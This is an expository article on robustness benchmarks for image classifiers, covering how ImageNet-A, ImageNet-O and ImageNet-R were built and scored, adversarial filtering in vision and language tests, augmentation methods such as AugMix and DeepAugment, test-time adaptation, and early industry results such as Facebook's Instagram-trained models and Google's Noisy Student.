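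Networks also apply classes too broadly, mistaking metal objects for sundials, thin radiating lines for harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders), and keyboards or calculators for digital clocks. Their predictions can be erratic too. In successive frames of an alligator swimming, the prediction jumped between unrelated classes, and predictions for other pictures of the same scene included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

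The team had seen many failures when it wrote these descriptions, and it published heatmaps showing which parts of some pictures influenced the prediction. But it did not measure how many of the 7,500 photographs involve a misleading background, colour or texture. A ResNet-50 can also misclassify a photograph because the object is small, partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. ImageNet-A probably contains many such photographs, and a model could do better on them without relying less on shortcuts.

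### First scores

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 percent right on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The table gives some of the first results on ImageNet-A, along with scores on ImageNet-O, which uses a different scoring method. Higher is better in both columns. Res2Net is a variant of ResNet that handles features at several scales within each block, and DeiT is a family of vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, with heavy data augmentation.

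| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-O score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| SqueezeNet | 1.1 | 15.3 |
| VGG-19 | 2.1 | 16.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.7 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 | 18.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8 | 17.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 (larger version) | 10.2 | 20.5 |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6 | 19.5 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
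| DeiT-small | 19.1 | 20.9 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2 | 24.8 |

The team trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch for the table. The two ResNet-50s used for filtering would score zero, or very close to it, by design. The new one classified 2.17 percent of the photographs correctly, about 163 of 7,500.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave a ResNet-50 further training on 80 percent of ImageNet-A and tested it on the other 20 percent. It classified fewer than 2 percent of the test photographs correctly, and the correct class was among its top five guesses for fewer than 5 percent. If most of the mistakes had one simple cause, the training should have corrected it, so the result suggests that the mistakes are varied. But the experiment was small, with about 6,000 training photographs, or 30 per class on average, compared with nearly 1,300 per class in ImageNet.

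### The bend at ResNet-50

A low score on ImageNet-A could mean that the photographs are hard for classifiers in general, or only that they are hard for ResNet-50 and anything weaker. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) could tell which because they had assembled 204 existing models of very different strengths. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they plotted the models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The trend bends sharply at the ordinary accuracy of ResNet-50. Models below that accuracy score close to the 0.5 percent expected from random guessing on ImageNet-A. Above it, each extra point of ordinary accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

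A simplified model explains both halves of the curve. Suppose that photographs differ only in difficulty, and that each classifier gets everything up to its own level right and everything beyond it wrong. If ResNet-50 gets a share $r$ of a large pool of photographs right, and the team keeps only the rest, then a classifier with accuracy $a$ on the whole pool has the following accuracy on the filtered set:

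$$\text{filtered accuracy}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{a-r}{1-r}\right)$$

A classifier weaker than ResNet-50 scores zero, because the team deleted every photograph it could classify correctly. A stronger classifier's score rises quickly. If $r$ is 0.9, the filtered set is a tenth of the pool, so each extra percentage point of accuracy on the pool adds ten points on the filtered set. This is close to what Taori and colleagues observed, but the match is partly luck, because the web photographs differed from ImageNet's and the students' choices, as well as the filter, shaped the final set.

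Real classifiers are less orderly than this. Even two copies of the same network disagree on some images if they are trained from different random starting values. Still, the mistakes of different networks must overlap heavily, because AlexNet gets more than half of ordinary ImageNet right but less than 2 percent of ImageNet-A. If the mistakes were unrelated, filtering with ResNet-50 would not change other networks' scores. The strict filter also helped keep scores low. A newly trained ResNet-50 would probably have classified correctly many of the photographs that the original two only just missed, but the ten crops and the 15 percent rule had removed most of them.

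Scores below the bend are therefore nearly useless for comparing models. With 7,500 photographs, the margin of error on a score of 2 percent is about 0.3 points either way, which is enough to cover the differences between VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. Above the bend, the scores separate models well but make small improvements look like large gains in robustness. At a rate of 8 points for each point of accuracy on ordinary photographs, a model could go from ResNet-50's 2.2 percent to DeiT-base's 28.2 percent by getting about three more ordinary photographs per hundred right.

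ImageNetV2, an attempt to rebuild the ImageNet test set, has no such bend. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, from AlexNet to the best models of 2018. The two slopes, 1.1 and 8, are not strictly comparable, because Recht and colleagues used all 1,000 classes. On ordinary ImageNet images from the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, good classifiers already get over 90 percent right, so a single point is a large share of the remaining errors. The flat stretch below ResNet-50 is clearer evidence of filtering than the difference in slopes.

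Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. Hendrycks and colleagues stressed that every other type of network they tried, including vision transformers, also did badly on photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. The two findings are compatible. The networks share weaknesses, and the best early scores were far below the roughly 90 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. But the size of the drop in accuracy depends on which network was used for filtering, so it is a poor measure of how robust other networks are.

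### The same thing in language tests

Models had already quickly learned to do well on an earlier filtered test, *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018). It has 113,000 questions that test common sense. Each gives the start of a scene from a video caption and four possible continuations, one of which is right. To make the wrong ones, the researchers had a language model write 1,023 endings for each caption. They trained simple classifiers to tell real endings from machine-written ones, replaced the endings that were easy to spot with ones that fooled the classifiers, and repeated this until the classifiers did little better than guessing. People got 88 percent of the finished questions right, and the best models at the time got less than 60 percent.

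Taori and colleagues report that about two months later, Google's new language model BERT scored 86 percent on SWAG. They took SWAG and ImageNet-A as evidence that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models available at the time.

But the causes differ. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had done it. When they removed the captions and left only the endings, BERT still got 74.8 percent right, and when they also shuffled the words of each ending, it got 60.4 percent. BERT could not have been reasoning about the scene in those tests. It had mostly learned to recognize the style of the machine-written endings, which the simpler classifiers had missed. ImageNet-A has no machine-made wrong answers to detect, so a model whose accuracy rises past the bend there has not used that particular shortcut.

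Zellers and his co-authors responded by building a new test, HellaSwag, with a better text generator and BERT itself as the filter. BERT's score fell to 47.3 percent, while people got 95.6 percent. Every other model they tried did worse than BERT, including one that dropped from 59 percent on SWAG to 33 percent on HellaSwag. A group could likewise refilter ImageNet-A with a modern classifier. This would make the test hard again but also move the bend to the new classifier.

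The most careful study of what filtering does to a test also comes from language research. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing tests with each of 18 language models in turn, then ran all 18 models on every filtered version. Stronger filters generally lowered all the models' scores. On one test, most models had scored between 80 and 90 percent, but none scored above 45 percent after the strongest filtering. The scores ended up so close together that a few questions could change the models' order, and the ranking depended on which model had done the filtering.

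Models that shared their pretrained base with the filter were affected most. Nearly all of them fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. ImageNet-A may put ResNets at a similar disadvantage. ResNet-18 is much more accurate than AlexNet on ordinary photographs but scores lower on ImageNet-A, 1.2 percent against 1.8. This is weak evidence, because scores so far below the bend mean little and SqueezeNet, which is not a ResNet, scores just as low.

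Phang and colleagues also found that the filters kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these were probably hard, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Image filters have the same tendency, because a network that correctly recognizes a damselfly will appear to be wrong if the label is "dragonfly". If 1 percent of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs had wrong labels and all of these survived the filter, they would make up about 9 percent of the 8,925 that remained. For this reason, the graduate students' work mattered a great deal, and later auditors looked for errors the students had missed.

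In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Subramani and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to object detectors, which find and name every object in a picture. They selected 7,934 photographs on which the detector EfficientDet-D7 had made confident mistakes, and human annotators checked that the mistakes were real. On the usual 0-to-100 scale for detectors, EfficientDet-D7 fell from 53.4 on a standard test to 13.6 on these photographs. Faster R-CNN, an older and much weaker detector, fell only from 21.2 to 13.5.

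Lau and colleagues concluded that better detectors were no more robust. The test's design makes that hard to establish, because the detector used to filter the images was also the strongest one they tested. Every other model was below any bend in the results, so the fast gains that Taori and colleagues saw above ResNet-50 could not have appeared. One comparison does suggest an extra penalty for the filter model. EfficientDet-D4, a smaller version of it that does worse on the standard test, scored slightly higher, at 15.0.

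### ImageNet-O: objects with no right answer

A classifier has to assign one of its classes even to an object that belongs to none of them. ImageNet-O tests whether it does so with low confidence, which is the best it can do.

The team removed the standard 1,000 classes from the full ImageNet collection. They kept the remaining pictures that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, then selected 2,000 of them by hand. Some of the objects are close relatives of ones in the standard classes, such as *Tyrannosaurus rex*, a relative of the standard triceratops class. Earlier researchers had often used textures, landscapes or synthetic blobs as their unfamiliar images, which a program can pick out without recognizing any object.

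To score a classifier, researchers mix the 2,000 pictures with 10,000 ordinary validation images, 50 from each of 200 standard classes. They sort all 12,000 by the classifier's confidence in its first guess, lowest first, and go down the list. At each point, precision is the share of pictures so far that are from the 2,000, and recall is the share of the 2,000 that have appeared. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ordering scores 100 percent and a random one about 16.7 percent, which is 2,000 divided by 12,000.

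ResNet-50 scored 16.2 percent, slightly worse than random, again largely because the team had picked pictures that made a ResNet-50 confident. Scores rose more slowly than on ImageNet-A, reaching only 24.8 percent for DeiT-base. None of the three other detection methods the team tried made a substantial difference. One, which adds a separate branch to the network to estimate confidence, lowered the score to 14.3 percent.

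Hendrycks and colleagues also advise using ImageNet-O only for models trained on just the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, because the test becomes trivial for a model trained on the full ImageNet collection. This restriction has become more limiting with time, since many later vision models pretrain on much larger collections that include most everyday objects.

### ImageNet-R: the same objects in other materials

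Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ImageNet-R to show recognizable objects without the texture that classifiers rely on. An embroidered lighthouse has the outline of a lighthouse but none of the stone or paint. People recognize such objects easily, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites earlier research that found they can recognize scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs.

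They chose 200 classes, a different set from the 200 in ImageNet-A, partly by how easy it was to find renditions. It was easy to find renditions of strawberries, for example, but not of radiators. They also avoided classes such as triceratops, for which ImageNet itself contains many models and drawings. Most of the pictures came from Flickr, where the team searched for a class name together with a style or material, such as "lighthouse cartoon". They also used search words such as graffiti, origami, tattoo, sculpture, plush object and video game. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, picked out the results that showed the object. Graduate students then checked the labels and removed pictures that contained more than one class.

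ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, an average of 150 per class. ResNet-50 classifies 36.1 percent of them correctly, compared with 92.1 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. This 56-point drop is easier to interpret than the one on ImageNet-A because no classifier was used to choose the pictures. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their comparison and found that results on it followed the same broad trends as those on other unfiltered sets.

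However, a single score covers very different tasks. A photograph of a plastic toy has depth, shading and a background, which a line drawing lacks, so two models with equal scores could have different strengths. How to interpret the score also depends on the training data. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, but a model trained on pictures from the web will have seen many paintings and drawings.

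### ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2

Developers who report results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R usually also report some of three other sets. One of these, ImageNet-Sketch, comes from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) and has 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its makers searched Google Images for "sketch of" and the class name, took 100 results per class and deleted the wrong ones. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet classified 12 percent of the images correctly. ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so scores on the two sets are not fully independent. It leaves out the mirrored duplicates, some entirely black images and a "pirate ship" class that contained the wrong pictures.

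For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomized the object's rotation, the background and the camera angle. A chair might be lying on its side on a bed. Because these conditions were random, a classifier cannot rely on the usual link between an object and its setting. The set has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes. On the 113 classes that match ImageNet classes, accuracy was 40 to 45 percent lower than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues forbid any training on the photographs, and they put a red border one pixel wide around each so that other researchers can spot them in a training set.

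For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's original collection method as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, from about the same years, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the same labelling instructions. Every model was less accurate on the 10,000 new images than on the original ones, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. Even without a classifier as a filter, the choice of photographs greatly affected the scores. When the group included only the easiest candidate images, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

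## Training experiments: what makes a classifier more robust

Most controlled experiments with these test sets start from a ResNet-50 and change one thing about its training.

### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), from the University of Tübingen, describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers used style transfer, in which a neural network repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four networks. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time and a ResNet-50 22.1 percent.

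Geirhos and his co-authors suspected the training images, because a network can classify many ImageNet photographs by texture alone. A network that could see only patches nine pixels wide, too small to contain most outlines, had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70 percent of the photographs. So they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of about 79,000. This replaced the original textures with brushwork unrelated to the class but kept most of the outlines. The patch network reached only 10 percent on these pictures, even after training on them. A ResNet-50 trained only on the restyled pictures chose the shape 81 percent of the time in the elephant-cat test.

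Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both ordinary and restyled pictures. This lowered its mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, with improvements on every corruption except brightness and zoom blur. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 1.5 points.

They attributed the gain to reliance on shape, because noise, rain and snow disturb texture but leave an object's outline fairly stable. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of shape. Restyling also gives a network much more varied pictures to learn from, which might help whether or not the network comes to rely on outlines. The explanation also fits blur poorly, since the network trained only on restyled pictures handled blurred images worse than an ordinary one, possibly because paintings are full of sharp edges.

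### AugMix and DeepAugment

Restyling is a form of data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) looked for a simpler form that needs no paintings. They had to avoid two problems. A network trained on one fixed distortion tends to memorize it, and a long chain of random edits can make a picture unrecognizable.

AugMix starts by copying the image three times. To each copy it applies between one and three simple operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels, and it picks the operations and their strengths at random. It blends the three copies using random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1, then blends the result with the original image $x$ using another random weight $m$:

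$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

The original keeps the result recognizable, while the random choices make each one different. Training uses two such blends per image. The network computes class probabilities $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the blends, and training reduces the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\text{KL}\big(p_j\,\|\,\bar{p}\big)$$

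where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the three sets of probabilities. The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. The second, in which KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, is a penalty for giving different answers to versions of the same picture. The constant $\lambda$ sets its weight.

To respect the rule about ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and his co-authors left out noise, blur and any operation that changes contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness. AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, its error on ordinary images from 23.9 to 22.4 percent, and its mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2 to 37.4. The starting mCE of 80.6 is almost four points higher than the usual 76.7 for the same design, a gap half as large as the gain from restyling. A later paper by an overlapping group attributes its own 80.6 to a different codebase. Comparing scores from different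 papers is therefore risky, but AugMix's gain is about the same from either baseline, since the later paper reports a drop from 76.7 to 65.3.

The group measured the effect of each component on CIFAR-10-C, a damaged version of a collection of small pictures in ten classes. An ordinary network got 26.9 percent of these wrong. The variety from random chains of operations accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the error to 17.0 percent on its own. Blending the chains cut it to 13.1 percent, and adding the penalty for disagreement cut it to 11.2 percent.

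DeepAugment, introduced with ImageNet-R in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, creates training images by passing photographs through altered neural networks. Hendrycks and colleagues used two image-to-image networks, one built to enlarge pictures and one to compress and reconstruct them. They altered the networks at random, for example by setting some weights to zero, reversing the sign of others or scrambling the signals between layers, which left the photographs distorted but usually recognizable. They ran all of ImageNet through each network, saved the results, and trained a ResNet-50 on the two distorted collections together with the original. The ResNet-50's mCE was 60.4, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.6.

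The particular distortions seem to matter little. When the group replaced the two networks with untrained ones that had random weights, the error on ImageNet-R was 57.6 percent, compared with 57.8 percent with the originals.

The same paper includes a more controlled test of network size than the early comparison of existing networks. ResNets with 50, 152 and 500 layers, all trained with the same code, had mCEs of 80.6, 74.0 and 68.5. Judging by the two papers' matching baselines, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE as much as a tenfold increase in layers did.

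### One set of changes, three test sets

The next table shows how the same networks perform on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Every network except the last is a ResNet-50. Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples. Self-attention here means extra modules that help a network relate distant parts of an image. ImageNet-21K is the full ImageNet collection.

| Change | Ordinary error (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
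|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 | 68.6 | 1.7 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 62.1 | – |
| Restyled images | 25.4 | 69.3 | 58.5 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 58.9 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 57.8 | 3.5 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 3.9 |
| Self-attention (CBAM) | 22.4 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 6.9 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 11.4 |
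| ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-50 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 6.1 |

Whether AugMix or pretraining appears more robust depends on the test set. AugMix, pretraining and self-attention give almost the same error on ordinary images, so ordinary accuracy cannot explain their differences on other test sets. On ImageNet-R, AugMix is about four points better than the other two. On ImageNet-A, the pretrained network classifies three times as many images correctly as the AugMix network.

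AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered the error on ImageNet-R by almost eleven points. Hendrycks and his co-authors took this as evidence that methods developed on artificially damaged images can help with natural shifts, which Taori and colleagues had doubted. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data lowered the error by only 1.1 points, but this is weak evidence about pretraining in general, since ImageNet's collectors tried to keep drawings and paintings out. Pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram pictures cut its error from 57.5 to 24.2 percent. Because Instagram contains so much artwork, however, Hendrycks's group could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a real shift for that network.

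Augmentation helped much less on ImageNet-A. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues also tried several methods that are missing from the table. Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, reached 4.4 percent accuracy. Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, reached 6.6 percent. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another, reached 7.3 percent, the largest gain of the three at about five points. In the AugMix experiments, however, Cutout and CutMix slightly raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C, from 29.0 percent to just over 30. Covering or replacing part of a picture may teach a network to manage with less of the object, which would help with partly hidden animals but not with noise.

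Pretraining on ImageNet-21K added nine points, but pretraining on a large collection of scenes lowered accuracy to 1.6 percent, so the kind of data mattered as well as the amount. Switching to the Res2Net design added twelve points. None of these gains is as large as it seems, because ResNet-50 is at the bend in the ImageNet-A curve.

In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) tried to make classifiers rely less on misleading backgrounds. They used other AI models to mark the distinctive parts of each object, such as a bird's beak and wings, in 1,500 training images. Then they briefly trained existing networks further, penalizing them for relying on pixels outside the marked parts. In one of their comparisons, a vision transformer's accuracy rose from 16.1 to 26.1 percent on ImageNet-A but only from 33.8 to 36.7 percent on ImageNet-R, where many pictures have little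 background. The difference fits the idea that backgrounds cause many of the mistakes on ImageNet-A. However, the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's tables give different final ImageNet-A scores for this network, between 24 and 28 percent.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* sums up its results for four broad methods in a chart of pluses and minuses. "Blurry photographs" are 1,000 naturally blurred pictures from Flickr, which the group collected to check the artificial blurs in ImageNet-C.

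| Method | ImageNet-C | Blurry photographs | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | helps | helps | helps | helps |
| Self-attention | helps | helps | helps | no clear help |
| Diverse data augmentation | helps | helps | no clear help | helps |
| Pretraining | helps | helps | helps | no clear help |

Larger models would do best on these four sets, but even they made no clear difference on a set of clothing photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they had tried helps everywhere. They call the chart "highly simplified", and some of its entries are debatable. For example, "diverse data augmentation" covers restyling, AugMix and DeepAugment but not CutMix, another form of augmentation, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-A slightly more than the self-attention modules that were given a plus there. The broader conclusion does not depend on these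 entries, because the methods rank so differently from one test set to another.

### General robustness or resemblance to the test

A lower mCE could mean that a network handles unfamiliar corruptions better in general, or that its training images resembled the test images. Training on speckle noise is a clear example of the second. It reduced ResNet-50's average corruption error from 82 to 51 on the three noise corruptions, but only from 76 to 73 on the other twelve. The three noise corruptions, a fifth of the test, therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the improvement in mCE.

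Resemblance to the test corruptions is harder to spot with AugMix, which uses neither noise nor blur. Its largest gain was on motion blur, where the corruption error fell from 78 to 59, perhaps because blending several shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur. DeepAugment also helped most on noise, but it lowered the corruption errors on the other twelve types by more than 12 points on average, so it does more than train the classifier on noise.

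Researchers can compare kinds of damage more systematically by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies). Dong Yin and four co-authors described such a test in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). A researcher adds one wave pattern at a time to every test image and records the error. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,024 patterns. Broad bands had little effect on an ordinary network, but fine stripes raised its error above 80 percent. The AugMix network did equally well on broad bands and made far fewer errors on medium and fine stripes.

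A method can help at one end of this range and hurt at the other. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table misclassifies 46 percent of ordinary images. Judging by its corruption errors, it gets about 49 percent of JPEG-compressed images wrong, so compression hardly affects it. In fog, which mostly adds broad, soft patches of brightness, it gets about 97 percent wrong, compared with 54 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training against tiny changes to pixels seems to have made it insensitive to fine detail but much more vulnerable to fog.

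*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) directly tested whether networks do better on corruptions that resemble their training augmentations. It represented each image transformation as a point in a feature space, where transformations with similar visual effects lie close together, and measured how close each augmentation came to each test corruption. Closeness correlated strongly with better performance.

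The study's second experiment produced ImageNet-C̄, a set of corruptions chosen to be unfamiliar, including checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves and the rippling light on the bottom of a swimming pool. Networks trained with recent augmentation methods were significantly less robust to these corruptions than to those in the existing benchmark. Mintun concluded that such methods may not generalize well beyond that benchmark. The study provides stronger evidence than a single score because it tested many pairs of augmentations and corruptions, then checked the pattern on new corruptions.

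The gains on ImageNet-R are evidence that resemblance between training and test images doesn't explain all of the improvement. Restyled training is a weak example, because it shows networks the textures of paintings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings. But AugMix and DeepAugment use no artwork and did about as well. Varied augmentation probably makes networks somewhat less dependent on fine texture, though by less than ImageNet-C scores suggest.

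Later methods have mostly tried to increase the variety of training images. Wang and colleagues describe PixMix, which mixes training images with pictures of fractals, and AFA, which adds wave patterns of random frequency to the colour channels. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as still a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

### Adjusting to the test images

Test-time adaptation starts after ordinary training has ended. The model receives the test images without their labels and uses them to adjust itself as it goes. Early methods worked on the batch normalization layers. For a signal $z$, such a layer computes

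$$\hat{z}=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation on the training images, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are parameters learned in training. Fog or noise shifts the signals, so the stored values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ no longer fit. The simplest remedy is to calculate new ones from a batch of foggy test images.

A method called Tent also changes the learned parameters. It measures the entropy of the model's class probabilities,

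$$H(p)=-\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k$$

which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it is undecided. Tent adjusts the normalization parameters after each batch to lower the entropy, so the model becomes more decisive. Entropy stands in for the missing labels, since confident predictions are more often right. The danger is that the model can also become more confident in its mistakes.

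Much of this research now uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies images by matching them to written class names. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 methods using the same code. The table shows a selection of their results, all for the ViT-B/16 vision transformer. The natural sets are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

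| Method | What it does | Average accuracy on four natural sets (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Classifies each image independently | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| Tent | Lowers entropy through the normalization layers | 57.6 | 26.9 |
| DeYO | Does the same, but filters out unreliable predictions | 57.9 | 35.0 |
| TPS | Shifts the model's representation of each class name | 63.0 | 27.4 |
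| ZERO | Takes a vote among altered copies of each image | 60.9 | 23.0 |
| R-TPT | Tunes the text prompt, with defences against attacks | 59.6 | 4.5 |

DeYO gained more than nine points on ImageNet-C and almost nothing on the natural sets, while TPS improved mainly on the natural sets. Huang and colleagues think normalization works well against corruptions because noise and blur change an image's basic statistics, which normalization layers control. R-TPT fell to 4.5 percent on ImageNet-C, a drop that would be easy to miss in a paper that tested only on natural images.

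*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) breaks the ImageNet-C results down by corruption. For the same type of CLIP model, Tent raised average accuracy only from 24.5 to 25.2 percent. Accuracy rose from 17.3 to 22.5 percent on the contrast corruption but fell from 11.1 to 5.2 percent on Gaussian noise. When almost nine in ten predictions are wrong to begin with, making the model more confident mostly reinforces its errors. The paper's own method, SubTTA, averaged 32.2 percent. It brings the model's image representations closer to those of the class names and discards the components unrelated to any class.

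Errors can also build up. In one experiment, Huang and his co-authors took a method that normally resets the model after every image and let the changes to the model accumulate instead. The model did well on the first 500 images, but its accuracy fell below 10 percent within the first 2,000 and ended near 3 percent.

These scores should not be ranked with those of fixed models. ImageNet-C was meant to test how a classifier handles damage it has not been adapted to, and these models adapt to the test images themselves. Adaptation papers also tend to report plain accuracy instead of mCE. Adaptation can require considerable extra computation, and one method in Huang's comparison takes 21 seconds per image.

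The order of the test images can also affect a method's accuracy. When Huang and colleagues presented the images one class at a time, a method called MOON, which looks for patterns in the labels of a whole batch, reached 71.0 percent. Most other methods stayed close to the accuracy of the unadapted model, which is the same in any order.

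## Noisy Student and the first headline results from industry

By 2019 Facebook and Google were training networks with hundreds of millions of parameters on image collections that no university could match. Each of their early results on the new test sets came from one very large model that differed from earlier ones in several ways at once, so the causes of its performance have to be inferred from whatever comparisons are available.

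### An outside test of Facebook's models

Facebook had trained a family of ResNeXt-101 networks on about a billion Instagram pictures, with users' tags as rough labels, and then trained them further on ImageNet. It released the networks publicly, and in July 2019 Emin Orhan of New York University ran them on the new test sets. His paper, *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, includes a comparison that is close to a controlled experiment, between two networks of the same design, one trained only on ImageNet and one trained on Instagram first. The Instagram network had an mCE of 51.7, against 66.6 for the other, and a flip rate on ImageNet-P of 38.8 against 46.1. Its accuracy on ordinary images was less than three points higher, at 82.2 percent against 79.3.

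Orhan attributed the whole difference to the training data. That is probably mostly right, but the two networks were trained separately, and the runs may also have differed in length and settings. Facebook had also trained three wider versions on Instagram pictures. The widest, with 829 million parameters, reached an mCE of 45.7 and a flip rate of 27.8, compared with previous best published scores of 60.4 and 43.2. Of the 21-point drop in mCE, about 15 points came with the Instagram pictures and 6 with the extra width.

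The relative mCE, which had barely moved between AlexNet and ResNet-50, also fell, from 91.1 to 61.8. But the Instagram networks still differed from people in other ways. On pictures like the cat with elephant skin, the widest network classified by shape only 42.8 percent of the time, less than half as often as people. The networks also remained vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The one with the same design as the ImageNet network kept 34.4 percent accuracy when the attack took ten steps to find its pixel changes, but only 0.1 percent when it took fifty.

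### The ImageNet-A score that changed

In August 2019, Orhan's paper *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* reported a score of 16.6 percent on ImageNet-A for the widest network. He concluded that more data of the same kind was unlikely to solve the problem. The December version reports 61.0 percent for the same network and calls the improvement substantial.

Orhan did not explain the change, but the ImageNet-trained network's score also rose, from 2.3 to 10.2 percent, the same figure that the *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* lists for that network. The earlier scores therefore probably came from an evaluation error, and the later ones deserve more trust. On the corrected figures, Instagram training raised the smallest network's accuracy from 10.2 to 45.4 percent without any change to its design. Orhan did not change the ImageNet-C scores.

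Between August and December, anyone who compared a new model with Facebook's on ImageNet-A would have used a figure nearly four times too low. The error occurred even though Orhan had public models and test images and no commercial interest in the outcome.

### How Noisy Student works

Google's Noisy Student, published in November 2019, was a way to train image classifiers on unlabeled pictures. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) used JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million pictures. They ignored JFT's labels and removed any pictures that appear in the ImageNet validation set.

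The team first trained an EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet in the ordinary way, reaching 85.0 percent accuracy. This network, the teacher, assigned each JFT picture a set of class probabilities, called a pseudo-label, which might be 70 percent dragonfly and 20 percent damselfly. The team kept only pictures that a small network classified with more than 30 percent confidence, took at most 130,000 per class, and repeated some pictures where a class had too few. This reduced the 300 million pictures to 81 million distinct ones, or 130 million including repeats.

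Next they trained a student on the ImageNet pictures and the pseudo-labelled ones together. The method requires a student at least as large as its teacher. Here it was an EfficientNet-L2 with 480 million parameters, about seven times as many as the B7. Training reduces the sum

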